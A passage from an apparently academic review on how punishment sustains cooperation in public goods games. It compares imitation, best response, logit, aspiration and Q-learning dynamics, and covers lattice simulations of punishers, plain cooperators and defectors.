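The same check gives a better result for pool punishment. In García and Traulsen (2019), *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, players first choose to support a pool that fines defectors, a pool that fines contributors, both or neither. Supporting a pool costs 0.7, and each supporter adds 1.5 to the fine. In this version, each contribution goes only to the other four group members, though everyone still earns 2 if all contribute.

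If players can't see which pools exist before they decide whether to contribute, anti-social pools lower cooperation by about six percentage points. If players can see the pools, they can make contributing depend on which ones are in place. There are 16 rules for when to contribute and four choices of which pools to support, which gives 64 strategies, plus abstaining for a total of 65.

In simulations with 50 players and all 65 strategies, two types came to share the population. Supporters fund the pool for punishing defectors and also contribute. Opportunists fund nothing and contribute only when that pool exists. One supporter is enough to create the pool, so a supporter always earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter and 0 if none is. If a share x of the population are opportunists, their average payoff is 2(1 − x⁴), which equals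 1.3 when x is about 77%. At that point, 23% of the population are supporters and 73% of groups contain at least one.

Opportunists are second-order free riders, but they can't drive out the supporters. As supporters become rarer, more groups have no pool and opportunists earn nothing in them, so supporting the pool becomes the better strategy again. Plain cooperators would upset this balance because they contribute even where there is no pool, but opportunists exploit plain cooperators. A single supporter of the anti-social pool also does worse than the others, earning at most 0.8 while everyone else earns 1.3. The balance holds in a compulsory game too, so it doesn't need abstainers to get started. It depends on a reliable signal, before anyone contributes, that punishment is in place, and fines imposed after the game can't provide one.

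### A small pull towards the majority

Conformist copying helps counter the slow loss of punishers once cooperation exists. Henrich and Boyd's point that sustaining punishment takes much less conformity than sustaining contributions also holds in the running example. When 1% of the population defects through mistakes or exploration, plain cooperators earn only 0.012 more than punishers, while a defector's advantage in a population without punishment is 0.4, about 33 times as large.

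Suppose that conformity is worth a × (2x − 1) in payoff to punishing, where x is the punishers' share of all contributors. The bonus is zero when they are evenly split, rises to a when all contributors punish, and is negative when punishers are in the minority. Punishers then gain on plain cooperators if the bonus exceeds the 1.2z that plain cooperators save when a share z of the population defects:

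a(2x − 1) > 1.2z

With a = 0.05 and 1% of the population defecting, punishers spread among contributors if they start above 62%. With no defectors, a majority of punishers grows under any positive a, whereas it would drift without conformity. But if 5% defect, plain cooperators lead punishers by 0.06, so a = 0.05 is too weak to sustain punishment at any share of punishers. Frequent exploration keeps supplying defectors, so it makes weak conformity less useful for sustaining punishment.

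Hauert and colleagues leave conformity out of their model to avoid making the problem too easy. They suggest that conformity could maintain punishment once optional participation has established it. But conformity could also maintain a majority of abstainers who punish anyone who contributes.

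## Updating from one's own payoffs in a well-mixed population

A defector who copies a punishing cooperator starts to contribute and to punish at the same time. In the imitation model of Helbing and colleagues, for example, players copy contributing and punishing together as a single strategy. Players who update from their own payoffs can adopt either behavior without the other. Whether they ever start punishing depends on their update rule.

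### Best response

Best response is a myopic rule. A player picks the strategy that would earn the most against what the others are doing now and ignores how they might react later.

Take the usual values (n = 5, r = 3, c = 0.3, f = 1), and let x be the share of punishing cooperators in the population and z the share of defectors. Every strategy receives the same average amount from other players' contributions, so a player only has to compare the rest of each strategy's payoff.

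| Strategy | Average payoff, leaving out others' contributions | With 20% punishers and 80% defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −4x | −0.80 |
| Contribute without punishing | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| Contribute and punish | −0.4 − 1.2z | −1.36 |

Contributing earns more than defecting if punishers make up more than 10% of the other players, the same share that kept rare defectors out under imitation. In general, the threshold is (1 − r/n) / [(n − 1)f]. It does not depend on c, because a player who only contributes does not bear the cost of punishing. Punishing costs an average of 1.2z, so it is never the best response while any defector remains, even when fines make contributing better than defecting.

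In the last column, an imitating defector would keep defecting, while a best responder becomes a plain cooperator, even though the population has no plain cooperators yet.

This doesn't last. Suppose players in a large population revise their strategies one at a time, in random order. By the time half of them have revised, the punishers' share has fallen from 20% to 10%, the defectors' share from 80% to 40%, and the other 50% are plain cooperators. From then on, defecting yields a higher payoff, and contributions fall to zero.

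| Starting population | Imitation (replicator equation) | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% punishers, 80% defectors | Defectors take over | Contributors rise to 60%, then defectors take over |
| 50% punishers, 50% defectors | Punishers take over | Contributors rise to 90%, then defectors take over |
| Equal thirds, with plain cooperators | 37% punishers, 63% plain cooperators | Contributors rise to 90%, then defectors take over |

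In the second row, imitation preserves punishment only because nobody in the population contributes without punishing. If best responders also had to choose between defecting and both contributing and punishing, they would need the same 31% of punishers as imitators do. Punishment is protected here because it is tied to contributing, and copying matters because players cannot copy a strategy that separates the two when nobody uses one.

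Best response also makes small disadvantages much more damaging. When defectors are rare, imitators give up punishing only slowly, but a best responder stops if punishing lowers its payoff at all. In a population of 100 with 50 punishers and a single defector, on average about half of the punishers have stopped punishing by the time the defector revises its strategy. There is about a one in five chance that too few punishers remain by then to make contributing worthwhile, in which case cooperation collapses.

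If everyone revises at once, the collapse takes two rounds. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) calls this version of best response Cournot dynamics. If the population starts with equal shares of plain cooperators, punishers and defectors, everyone becomes a plain cooperator in the first round. Because no punishers remain, everyone defects in the second.

### Adding noise

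The logit rule is a smoothed version of best response, as *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) describes it. Better strategies are more likely to be chosen, but worse ones still have a chance. A player chooses strategy i with probability

exp(payoff of i / K) / sum of exp(payoff of j / K) over all strategies j

The rule becomes best response as K approaches zero and random choice as K grows. With only two strategies, it is the Fermi formula with the payoff the player would get from the other strategy in place of the payoff of the player being imitated.

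Noise can reverse the outcome. The shares below come from solving the logit formula for the running example, starting from equal thirds. They are not from a published model.

| Noise K | Punishers | Plain cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| 10 | 33% | 35% | 32% |

When defectors are rare, punishing costs almost nothing, so a player whose choices are even slightly noisy is nearly indifferent between punishing and not. About half of the contributors therefore punish, far more than the 10% needed to deter defection. With K = 0.05, players are too sensitive to the cost of punishing, and the punishers disappear before the defectors do.

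When noise is low (K = 0.1), the outcome depends on the starting point, because a population of 98% defectors and 2% plain cooperators also sustains itself. With K = 0.5, cooperation takes over even if everyone starts as a defector. At that noise level, 97% contribute when they can punish defectors, compared with only 31% when they can't.

But this success depends on leaving out anti-social punishment, as it did in the models with frequent exploration. If players can also pay to fine contributors, on the same terms, the model has the eight strategies that Hauser and colleagues used. With K = 0.5, contributions then fall to about 2%, compared with 31% without any punishment. Noise sustains whichever kind of punishment currently has few targets, because that kind costs almost nothing. Since hardly anyone contributes, about half of the players fine contributors, while only 9% fine defectors.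 With K = 0.1, either cooperation or defection can sustain itself, but a population that starts with all eight strategies equally common ends up defecting.

### When someone else supplies the fines

It is much easier to get best responders to contribute if the fines don't depend on their own willingness to punish. In a population of 100, ten punishers who never change strategy are enough to make contributing the best response for everyone else. Once the others all contribute, the ten have nobody to fine, so being punishers doesn't reduce their payoffs. The same threshold would work for imitators, provided there were some plain cooperators for them to copy.

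An institution that fines every defector an amount F has the same effect if F is above 0.4. The effect of noise is also easy to calculate in this case, using a result about introspection dynamics. Under this rule, a player compares its current payoff with what one alternative would have earned, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi formula. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, add random exploration and prove an exact formula for games in which the gain from switching doesn't depend on what the others do. The public goods game is one of them. Their model has no punishment, but a fixed fine only lowers the payoff from defecting by a constant, so the formula still applies. The long-run probability of contributing is

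(1 − 2μ) / (1 + exp[(0.4 − F)/K]) + μ

where μ is the probability of exploring by contributing, and also the probability of exploring by defecting.

With K = 0.1 and μ = 5%, players contribute 7% of the time without a fine, 50% with a fine of 0.4 and 95% with a fine of 1. With K = 0.5, the figures are 33%, 50% and 74%. Noise and exploration make contributions less sensitive to the fine, but players still contribute half the time when it is 0.4. In the long run, the players behave like separate biased coins, as Foster and colleagues put it, so contributions can't collapse through a chain of players reacting to one another. Peer punishment lacks this stability because the fine depends on what the others choose. An institution still needs funding, and the formula doesn't specify who would pay for it.

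### Aspiration levels

Under an aspiration rule, a player compares its payoff only with a target A, and is more likely to switch the further it falls short. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* gives the probability of switching as

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − A) / K])

A punisher who follows this rule doesn't notice that plain cooperators earn more. Suppose half of the population punishes and 1% defects. Punishers earn about 1.96 on average, plain cooperators about 1.98, and defectors about 0.38. If everyone aspires to a payoff of 1 and there is little noise, only the defectors switch. If they pick one of the other two strategies at random, half of them become punishers. This rule therefore avoids the steady loss of punishers to second-order free riding that occurs under both imitation and best response.

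The outcome depends heavily on the aspiration level. Starting from equal thirds, plain cooperators earn 1.2, punishers 0.8 and defectors 0.27. With very little noise, the same assumptions lead to four different results:

- If players aspire to 0.2, everyone is satisfied and a third of the population goes on defecting.
- If they aspire to 0.5, only defectors are dissatisfied, and the population ends up half punishers and half plain cooperators.
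- If they aspire to 1, punishers and defectors both switch at first. Once defectors fall below about 28%, punishers are satisfied too, and the population settles at 42% punishers and 58% plain cooperators.
- If they aspire to 1.5, nobody is satisfied, and constant random switching keeps the three strategies equally common.

These results are derived from the running example. Published work on aspiration in well-mixed populations has mostly studied games without punishment, but it also finds that the aspiration level affects cooperation. In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023) find both gradual and abrupt changes in cooperation, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation depends nonlinearly on the aspiration level.

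What players do when satisfied also matters. In *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate*, Lim and Wittek (2018) propose a rule under which players defect when their payoff meets the target and cooperate when it doesn't. In a two-player game in which cooperating costs ρ and gives the other player 1, cooperators are in the majority if the target is above (1 − ρ)/2. However, this rule would be a poor basis for a norm of contributing, since players stop contributing once their payoff meets the target.

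### When aspiration and imitation favour different strategies

The aspiration level drops out of the comparison when payoffs have only a slight influence on switching, which is known as weak selection. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* derives a condition for this case that applies to any game with two strategies. Let D(m) be the payoff lead of punishers over defectors when m of the other n − 1 players are punishers. Punishers are then more common than defectors on average if

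sum over m of [number of ways to choose m from n − 1] × D(m) > 0

The corresponding condition for imitation, which also assumes that exploration is rare, is

sum over m of D(m) > 0

The weights differ because the two update rules produce different mixtures of strategies over time. Under aspiration, players keep switching in both directions, so the population stays close to an even split and most groups are mixed. Under imitation with rare exploration, the whole population uses a single strategy until a newcomer's strategy spreads to everyone, and every mixture along the way gets equal weight.

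With the usual values, the leads are −1.6, −0.3, 1.0, 2.3 and 3.6 for m from 0 to 4. Their plain sum is 5. With the aspiration weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the sum is 16. Both sums are positive, so both rules favour punishers over defectors.

They always agree when each punisher adds the same amount to the fine, because the lead then rises linearly and both sums have the same sign as its middle value, D(2). In the running example, D(2) is positive whenever f exceeds c by more than 0.2. The advantage is small under weak selection, though. With K = 10, Lim and Wittek's approximation for the standard aspiration rule gives a population of about 51% punishers.

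The rules can disagree if fines from different punishers don't add together. Suppose that a defector pays a single fine of 1.2 if at least one of the others punishes, however many do, while each punisher still pays 0.3 per defector. The leads become −1.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their plain sum is −0.2, so imitation favours defectors, but the weighted sum is 2, so aspiration favours punishers. The rules disagree for any single fine between about 1.07 and 1.25, because m = 0, the only case in which none of the others punishes, has a fifth of the weight under imitation and a sixteenth under aspiration. A fine that required all four of the others to punish would have the opposite effect, helping punishers more under imitation.

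Imitation and aspiration can also disagree about contributing itself. In one published example, ten players lose everything unless enough of them contribute. If seven contributors are needed, the two conditions imply that imitation favours contributing when r is above 3, while aspiration favours it when r is above about 0.73.

Both conditions assume that everyone follows the same rule. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, let players differ in how readily they switch when dissatisfied. In public goods games, the overall share of contributors is the weighted average of the shares that each type would produce alone, even when selection is strong. This result would still hold with a fixed fine, for the same reason that the introspection formula does.

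### Q-learning

A Q-learner doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance, because it estimates them from experience. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, where the state is whatever information the player uses to decide. Usually it takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one at random. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took. Zheng and colleagues give the formula as

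new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a punisher estimates the value of punishing at 1, its payoff this round is 0.2, and the highest value in the next state is also 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.97.

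If the table has only one state and the population is stable, the future term is the same for every action. The learner then ranks actions by their average immediate payoff and, except when it explores, stops punishing, as a best responder would. A high discount factor doesn't change that. Punishing can become worthwhile only if the state reflects what other players do, so the learner can connect punishing now with contributions later.

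Even then, random mixing makes the connection weak, because deterring a defector mostly benefits strangers. Suppose that a single fine of 0.3 turned a defector into a permanent contributor without affecting anyone else. The punisher would gain 0.6 each time the two met again. In a fixed group of five, they meet every round, and the punisher comes out ahead if γ is above 0.33. If groups are drawn at random from a population of 100, they meet in only 4% of rounds, so γ would have to be above 0.93, or above 0.99 in a population of 1,000.

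Published models in which players look ahead and punish fit this calculation, since they involve groups whose members keep interacting. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* studies leaders and subordinates who update their strategies with "foresight", meaning that they care about future payoffs and consider how others will respond to their current actions. This gives leaders a reason to give up some payoff for enforcement. *Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight* finds that foresight lets groups overcome both first-order and second-order free riding. More powerful members specialise in punishing while weaker ones mostly contribute, though the extra cooperation doesn't always raise payoffs.

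Foresight is more demanding than Q-learning because players have to predict others' reactions rather than learn from experiencing them. Q-learners may still rediscover punishment by exploring. In the lattice model in *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), punishers nearly die out early and later partly recover.

People may also punish because they want to. A best responder who valued fining a defector at more than 0.3 would punish without any prospect of future gain. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* gives each agent in a public goods game a trait for how self-regarding or other-regarding it is, along with levels of contribution and punishment. Agents learn individually during their lives, but unfit ones die and newcomers take their traits from the survivors, so a process much like imitation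 selects the preferences that guide own-payoff updating.

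## Punishing cooperators on a square lattice under imitation

When imitators meet at random, cooperators who don't punish avoid the cost of punishing and gradually replace the punishers who protect them. A lattice can reverse this, even though punishing costs just as much. In simulations by Helbing and colleagues, the two types end up in separate clusters, and the punishers do better against the defectors around them than the other cooperators do.

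The simulations start with equal numbers of punishing cooperators, plain cooperators and defectors, scattered at random over the lattice. At each step, one player compares its total payoff from its five overlapping groups with that of a random neighbour. It may then copy the neighbour's strategy, with a probability given by the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. An iteration has as many steps as there are players, and the longest runs lasted a million iterations.

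Helbing and colleagues divide the fine f and the punishment cost c by four, so a defector loses the full f in a group only if all four other members punish, and a punisher loses the full c only if all four other members defect.

### Clusters without punishment

Under random mixing, defectors take over when r is below the group size of 5. On the lattice, plain cooperators survive without punishment if r is above 3.74, and they eliminate defectors if it is above 5.49. This effect is usually called network reciprocity. Cooperators in clusters mostly benefit one another, while defectors mostly have other defectors as neighbours. Helbing and colleagues take the two lattice thresholds from simulations by Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*.

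Suppose r is 3.8, so each contribution is worth 0.76 to every member of the group, and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the border benefits from 18 contributions across its five groups, including its own five. It receives 13.68 from these, or 8.68 after subtracting the 5 it contributed. The defector across the border benefits from seven contributions and earns 5.32. The defector is therefore very likely to copy the cooperator, although the cooperator would earn 1.2 more if it defected while its neighbors stayed the same.

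However, borders do not stay straight, and defectors sometimes get inside a cluster. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 15.2, while its neighbours earn 12.48, so they tend to copy it. The defectors then share groups with one another and have fewer cooperators to exploit. At r = 3.8 neither strategy can eliminate the other, and the clusters keep changing shape.

The upper threshold of 5.49 lies outside the social dilemma, because a contribution repays its own cost once r is above 5. Fixed neighbours alone therefore never eliminate defectors within the dilemma. Defectors survive slightly beyond it because imitators compare their earnings with their neighbours'. At r = 5.2, a lone defector among cooperators would earn 0.2 more by contributing, but it earns 1.88 more than each neighbour and so has no higher earner to copy.

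Szolnoki and colleagues found that groups of five sustain some cooperation at a lower r, relative to group size, than pairs do on the same lattice. When players almost always copy the higher earner, the lattice benefits cooperation most in groups of five but not at all in pairs. They attribute this difference to overlapping groups, which link players who are not direct neighbours.

### How punishers and plain cooperators separate

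Helbing and colleagues followed one case closely, with r = 3.8, a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2. Defectors soon spread across most of the lattice because the random starting pattern places some of them near almost every contributor. Small clusters of contributors survive where enough of them happened to start close together. After ten iterations, many of these clusters still contain both punishers and plain cooperators.

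In the middle of an island, nobody has a defector in any of their groups, so punishers have nobody to fine and earn the same as plain cooperators. The two types therefore copy each other with probability one half, as in the voter model, a standard model in which people repeatedly adopt the opinion of a random neighbour. In a small island, chance soon eliminates one of the two types. For example, if four of an island's ten members are punishers, the island has a 40% chance of ending up with only punishers, provided that defectors don't interfere before then.

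After 40 iterations, punishers and plain cooperators have largely separated, and most clusters border only on defectors. Punishers then gain ground from defectors faster than plain cooperators do. They have replaced most plain cooperators by iteration 150, and only punishers and defectors remain by iteration 1,000.

Where punishers and plain cooperators live side by side with defectors nearby, the plain cooperators earn more, but the punishers still win. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) describes an indirect contest in which defectors displace plain cooperators and punishers then displace the defectors. At r = 3.8, plain cooperators could live alongside defectors indefinitely without punishers, losing ground in some places and regaining it in others. When punishers are present, they take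 the ground that plain cooperators would have regained.

The type that eventually wins can trail other types for a long time. In one run of that study, defectors were the most common type at first, and plain cooperators were the most common after 100 iterations. Punishers became the majority only later.

Punishers withstand defectors better mainly because their fines add up inside a cluster. The table applies the payoff rules to the same case (r = 3.8, f = 0.3, c = 0.2) and compares a defector with a neighbouring contributor when all contributors are plain cooperators and when all are punishers.

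| Position of the defector | Lead over a plain cooperator | Fines it pays to punishers | Neighbouring punisher's cost | Lead over a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight border | −3.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3.5 |
| One site across the border | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Alone inside a cluster | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Punishment makes little difference on a straight border, where the defector meets few punishers. A defector alone inside a cluster meets four punishers in each of its groups and loses 1.5, while each neighbouring punisher loses only 0.1 by punishing. The defector still earns more than its neighbours, but its lead is half what it would be among plain cooperators. If it compares itself with one of these punishers, it has about a 7% chance of switching to punishing. Among plain cooperators, it would have only a 0.4% chance of switching to contributing.

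### What happens as the fine rises

At r = 3.8, punishers die out when fines are small, leaving the same mixture of plain cooperators and defectors that would exist without punishment. When the fine exceeds a threshold that depends on the cost of punishing, punishers survive and plain cooperators disappear.

This transition is abrupt. The final population contains no punishers just below the threshold and no plain cooperators just above it. Physicists call this a first-order transition, as when water freezes. The switch is complete because punishers and plain cooperators compete for the same territory, and even a small advantage against defectors decides the outcome if the competition lasts long enough.

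If the cost is below about 0.65, punishers at first share the lattice with defectors. As the fine rises further, the defectors' share shrinks and eventually reaches zero without a jump, which makes this transition continuous. With a cost of 0.1, the defectors disappear at a fine of 0.326. Just below that point, their share is proportional to

(0.326 − f)^0.584

Halving the distance to the critical fine therefore reduces the defectors' share by about a third. The exponent is that of directed percolation, a family of models in which something spreads by contact and cannot return once it has died out. Defection on this lattice behaves the same way, because players become defectors only by copying a defecting neighbour.

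At costs above 0.65, the mixture of punishers and defectors does not occur, and the population jumps straight to punishers only. Punishers win at any cost if the fine is high enough.

*Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) reports the corresponding results for r = 3.5, where plain cooperators cannot survive among defectors even when no punishers compete with them.

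| Synergy factor and cost | Low fine | Intermediate fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3.8, cost below about 0.65 | Plain cooperators and defectors | Punishers and defectors | Punishers only |
| r = 3.5, moderate cost, up to 0.51 | Defectors only | Punishers and defectors | Punishers only |
| r well below 3.5 | Defectors only | No mixed phase | Punishers only |

The critical fine of 0.326 is modest. Defecting saves a player a net 0.24 in each group at r = 3.8, so the fine outweighs the saving only if at least three of the other four members punish. Under random mixing with the same fine and a punishment cost of 0.1, punishers would need to make up about 80% of the population to do better than defectors, even if there were no plain cooperators. On the lattice, punishers win even though they start at a third of the population and lose most of their number in the first few iterations.

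### When the defectors disappear first

With a high fine and a low cost, defectors can die out while many plain cooperators remain. After that, only chance changes the shares of plain cooperators and punishers. Punishers usually take over eventually because they are the majority when the defectors disappear, but on a large lattice this can take so long that the mixture looks permanent.

Rare random exploration greatly speeds up the displacement of plain cooperators by punishers. Helbing and colleagues started a lattice of 1,600 by 1,600 sites with 60% punishers, 40% plain cooperators and no defectors. Without exploration, the shares barely changed in 10,000 iterations. With an exploration rate of one in a million, or two to three random changes per iteration on the whole lattice, punishers soon took over. Defectors who appeared among plain cooperators spread for a while, and punishers then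 displaced them. In a well-mixed population, the occasional return of defectors instead shifts the mix towards plain cooperators.

Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund studied punishment on a lattice in 2003. *Reward & Punishment* (Hauert, 2007), an online tutorial with simulations of this kind, describes a game in groups of three. At r = 2.2, cooperators and defectors coexist if nobody can punish. With punishment, defectors either take over or die out, leaving a frozen pattern of punishers and cooperators who don't punish. The outcome depends on the starting shares and positions of the strategies and, on small lattices, also on chance. Hauert remarks that the defectors usually seem to be winning until the contributors catch up.

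Plain cooperators can make up as much as 80% of the frozen pattern. Their share rises with r because they become better at displacing defectors without help. Reputation removes this advantage, as it did in the two-player game of Sigmund and colleagues. Punishers dominate for most values of r if players have a 10% chance of learning how willing their co-players are to punish, and if contributors defect when they know nobody will fine them.

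Helbing and colleagues use a somewhat different copying rule, in which players with equal payoffs still copy each other half the time, so a mixture of punishers and plain cooperators keeps changing. However, they attribute their new findings mainly to longer simulations and a wider range of fines and costs.

### Punishers of different diligence

In these models, a contributor either always punishes or never does. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) instead let six kinds of contributor compete, with punishment probabilities of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. As in their model of shared punishment, each defector receives a single fine and the punishers split the cost.

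With r = 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, contributors who always punish can eliminate defectors on their own, even if they start with only 8% of the lattice. Contributors who punish 60% of the time lose to defectors when they are the only contributors, even if they start as the majority. But if they start alongside contributors who always punish, they survive and can end up with almost half of the lattice, because they lose ground slowly enough for the stricter punishers to eliminate the defectors first. Contributors who punish 40% of the time lose ground too fast and die out, even if they start alongside contributors who always punish.

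At higher fines, many contributors who never punish survive because defectors disappear too quickly to displace them. Very effective punishment can therefore protect these second-order free riders, at least until drift or new defectors change the mix of strategies.

A milder punishment can separate the types more sharply. With r = 4.0 and a fine of about 0.2, the only contributors to survive are those who punish 60% of the time. Some other types could coexist with defectors if they were the only contributors. They die out here because no type eliminates the defectors at this fine, so the most effective type has unlimited time to displace the rest.

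Punishers can also vary how hard they punish. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, model plain cooperators, defectors, ordinary punishers, and punishers who double both the fine and its cost in some groups. With r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 (neither divided by group size), defectors stop dominating at a basic fine of 0.46 if the punishers double in groups where at least three of the five members contribute. The basic fine has to reach 0.54 if they double in the other groups instead.

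Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens at the borders between clusters. When punishers double their fines in mostly cooperative groups, they fine defectors who have just entered a cluster, and each defector they convert makes the neighbouring groups more cooperative. If they instead double their fines in mostly defecting groups, they spend the most where they are least likely to convert anyone.

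The paper describes this as a saving of about 15% compared with uniform punishment, but the figure comes from comparing the two doubling rules. A punisher who doubles the basic fine of 0.46 imposes a fine of 0.92, so the result is better evidence about where a heavy fine works best than about how light a fine can be. The threshold also depends on the starting pattern. When the simulations began with square blocks of a single strategy instead of a random mix, the less efficient rule needed a basic fine of 0.51 instead of 0.54.

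### When punishers need plain cooperators

Separation stops helping punishers when the cost of punishing is very high. *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods game with altruistic punishment* (Flores, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) sets the fine equal to the cost and divides neither by four, so a value of 1 corresponds to 4 in the units of Helbing and colleagues. Each player's payoff comes only from the group centred on that player, and K is 0.1.

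When the fine and cost are above 1 and r is below about 4.5, neither punishers nor plain cooperators survive among defectors without the other. Together, they can eliminate the defectors if r is above about 3. For r = 3.8 and a fine and cost of 1.5, Flores and colleagues surrounded four blocks of contributors with defectors. The block of plain cooperators and the block of punishers disappeared, while the two mixed blocks grew.

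The mixed clusters have a core of punishers and a thin outer layer of plain cooperators. They grow in three steps:

1. A defector copies a plain cooperator at the edge, so the cluster gains a site.
2. A plain cooperator at the edge, which neighbouring defectors exploit, copies a punisher from inside the cluster.
3. This new punisher fines the defectors next to it. A defector who has been fined now earns less than a neighbouring plain cooperator and copies it, and the cycle can start again.

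The third step requires a fine above 1. If a defector and a plain cooperator have the same number of contributors in their groups, the defector's payoff is 1 higher because it did not contribute, so a single fine above 1 brings it below the cooperator's.

The outer layer of plain cooperators keeps punishers from having to fine many defectors at once. A plain cooperator who has advanced one site beyond a straight border has three defecting neighbours and earns 0.52. A punisher in the same place would lose 4.5 by fining them and earn −3.98. Plain cooperators still free ride on the punishers, but they also occupy positions that punishers cannot hold.

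The number of punishers needed depends on r. Near the lowest r at which the partnership works, a cluster has almost five punishers for every plain cooperator, but at high r it has fewer than one. The partnership fails in a well-mixed population, where both types quickly die out at r = 3.8 with a fine and cost of 1.2.

### Few neighbours and slow mixing

Helbing and colleagues describe the limited number of neighbours as the only crucial feature of their lattice. They found that punishers could also displace plain cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. Results were similar on random networks and on small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones) if players had the same number of neighbours as on the lattice. They expect defectors to win again in very large groups, where everyone interacts with everyone else.

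But having few neighbours is not enough. Clusters form only if players copy those close to them, because copying distant players would keep placing defectors inside clusters and punishers among defectors. Frequent exploration has a similar effect. With r = 3.5 and a fine and cost of 0.6, punishers dominate up to an exploration rate of about one in a thousand. At about one in a hundred, random changes break up the clusters and defectors take over almost the whole lattice, even though each player still has only four neighbours.

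Movement also mixes the population. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) explains that random movement raises the effective number of neighbours, which favours defection, but can also help cooperators escape exploitation. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017) left half the sites empty and let punishers move away instead of punishing when they met too many defectors. Moving away from every defector never worked best against defectors. Staying to punish worked best when punishing reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly, while an intermediate readiness to leave worked best when the reduction was large.

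Punishment also generally has to be local. Wen, He and colleagues (2024, *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*) studied a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. When punishing cost 0.03, punishers who fined defecting neighbours eliminated defection with a fine of 0.26, while those who fined defectors two steps away needed a fine of 0.66. At intermediate fines, plain cooperators displaced the punishers who acted at a distance. Punishing at a distance did better only when both the fine and the cost were low. Defectors at the edge of a cluster were then within reach of more punishers, and the extra fines cost those punishers little.

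The success of punishers in the simulations of Helbing and colleagues also depends on nobody fining contributors. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) adds defectors who fine contributors. If these defectors and punishing cooperators are the only two types, cooperation cannot survive at r = 3.0, whatever the fine or cost. The way out is that anti-social punishment has a second-order free-rider problem too, because defectors who leave it to others save its cost.

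## Punishing defectors and pool punishment on the lattice

People sometimes break a rule themselves and still punish others for breaking it. Helbing and colleagues compare them to countries that miss their own emission targets under the Kyoto protocol, a climate treaty, but press other countries to meet theirs. On the lattice, such defectors can raise contributions, but only if punishing reduces their own payoff very little and the fine is neither too low nor too high.

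### Defectors who fine other defectors

The second model in *Punish, but not too hard* keeps the lattice, the copying rule and r = 3.8, but replaces cooperators who punish with defectors who punish, so contributors never punish. Punishing defectors fine every other defector in their groups, including one another. Helbing and colleagues found that punishing defectors die out at any fine f if the cost c is above about 0.095, whereas punishing cooperators win whatever the cost if the fine is high enough. With c = 0.01, the final population depends on f.

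| Fine | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Very low | Plain cooperators and plain defectors, as without punishment |
| Higher, up to 2.167 | Plain cooperators and punishing defectors |
| 2.167 to 3.878 | All three |
| Above 3.878 | Plain cooperators and plain defectors, as without punishment |

Without punishment, about a third of the players contribute at r = 3.8. When punishing defectors first replace plain defectors, they are about half as numerous as the plain defectors were, so the share of contributors rises to about two-thirds. Beyond a certain point, higher fines reduce cooperation until it returns to its level without punishment.

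A punishing defector never earns more than a plain defector would in the same position, and it earns less whenever it has other defectors to fine. But imitators compare themselves with their neighbours, and a punishing defector can earn more than the plain defector next to it. Two neighbours share two of their five groups, so the punishing defector's fines reduce its neighbour's payoff by 2 × f/4 = 0.5f. If everyone else nearby also defects, the punishing defector imposes 20 fines at a total cost of 5c, and earns more than its neighbour only if f is more than ten times c. If everyone else nearby contributes, it pays only 0.5c and earns more than its neighbour whenever f exceeds c, provided that both defectors benefit from equally many contributions.

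Punishing defectors therefore need cooperators nearby, both to exploit and to keep the cost of punishing down. In return, they keep plain defectors away from the cooperators, an arrangement Helbing and colleagues call an alliance. In a run with f = 0.6 and c = 0.05, punishing defectors at first lost ground to plain defectors. Once the right mixture of cooperators and punishing defectors had formed in some places, it spread across the lattice with an almost constant ratio between the two, and neither type could have held the new ground without the other.

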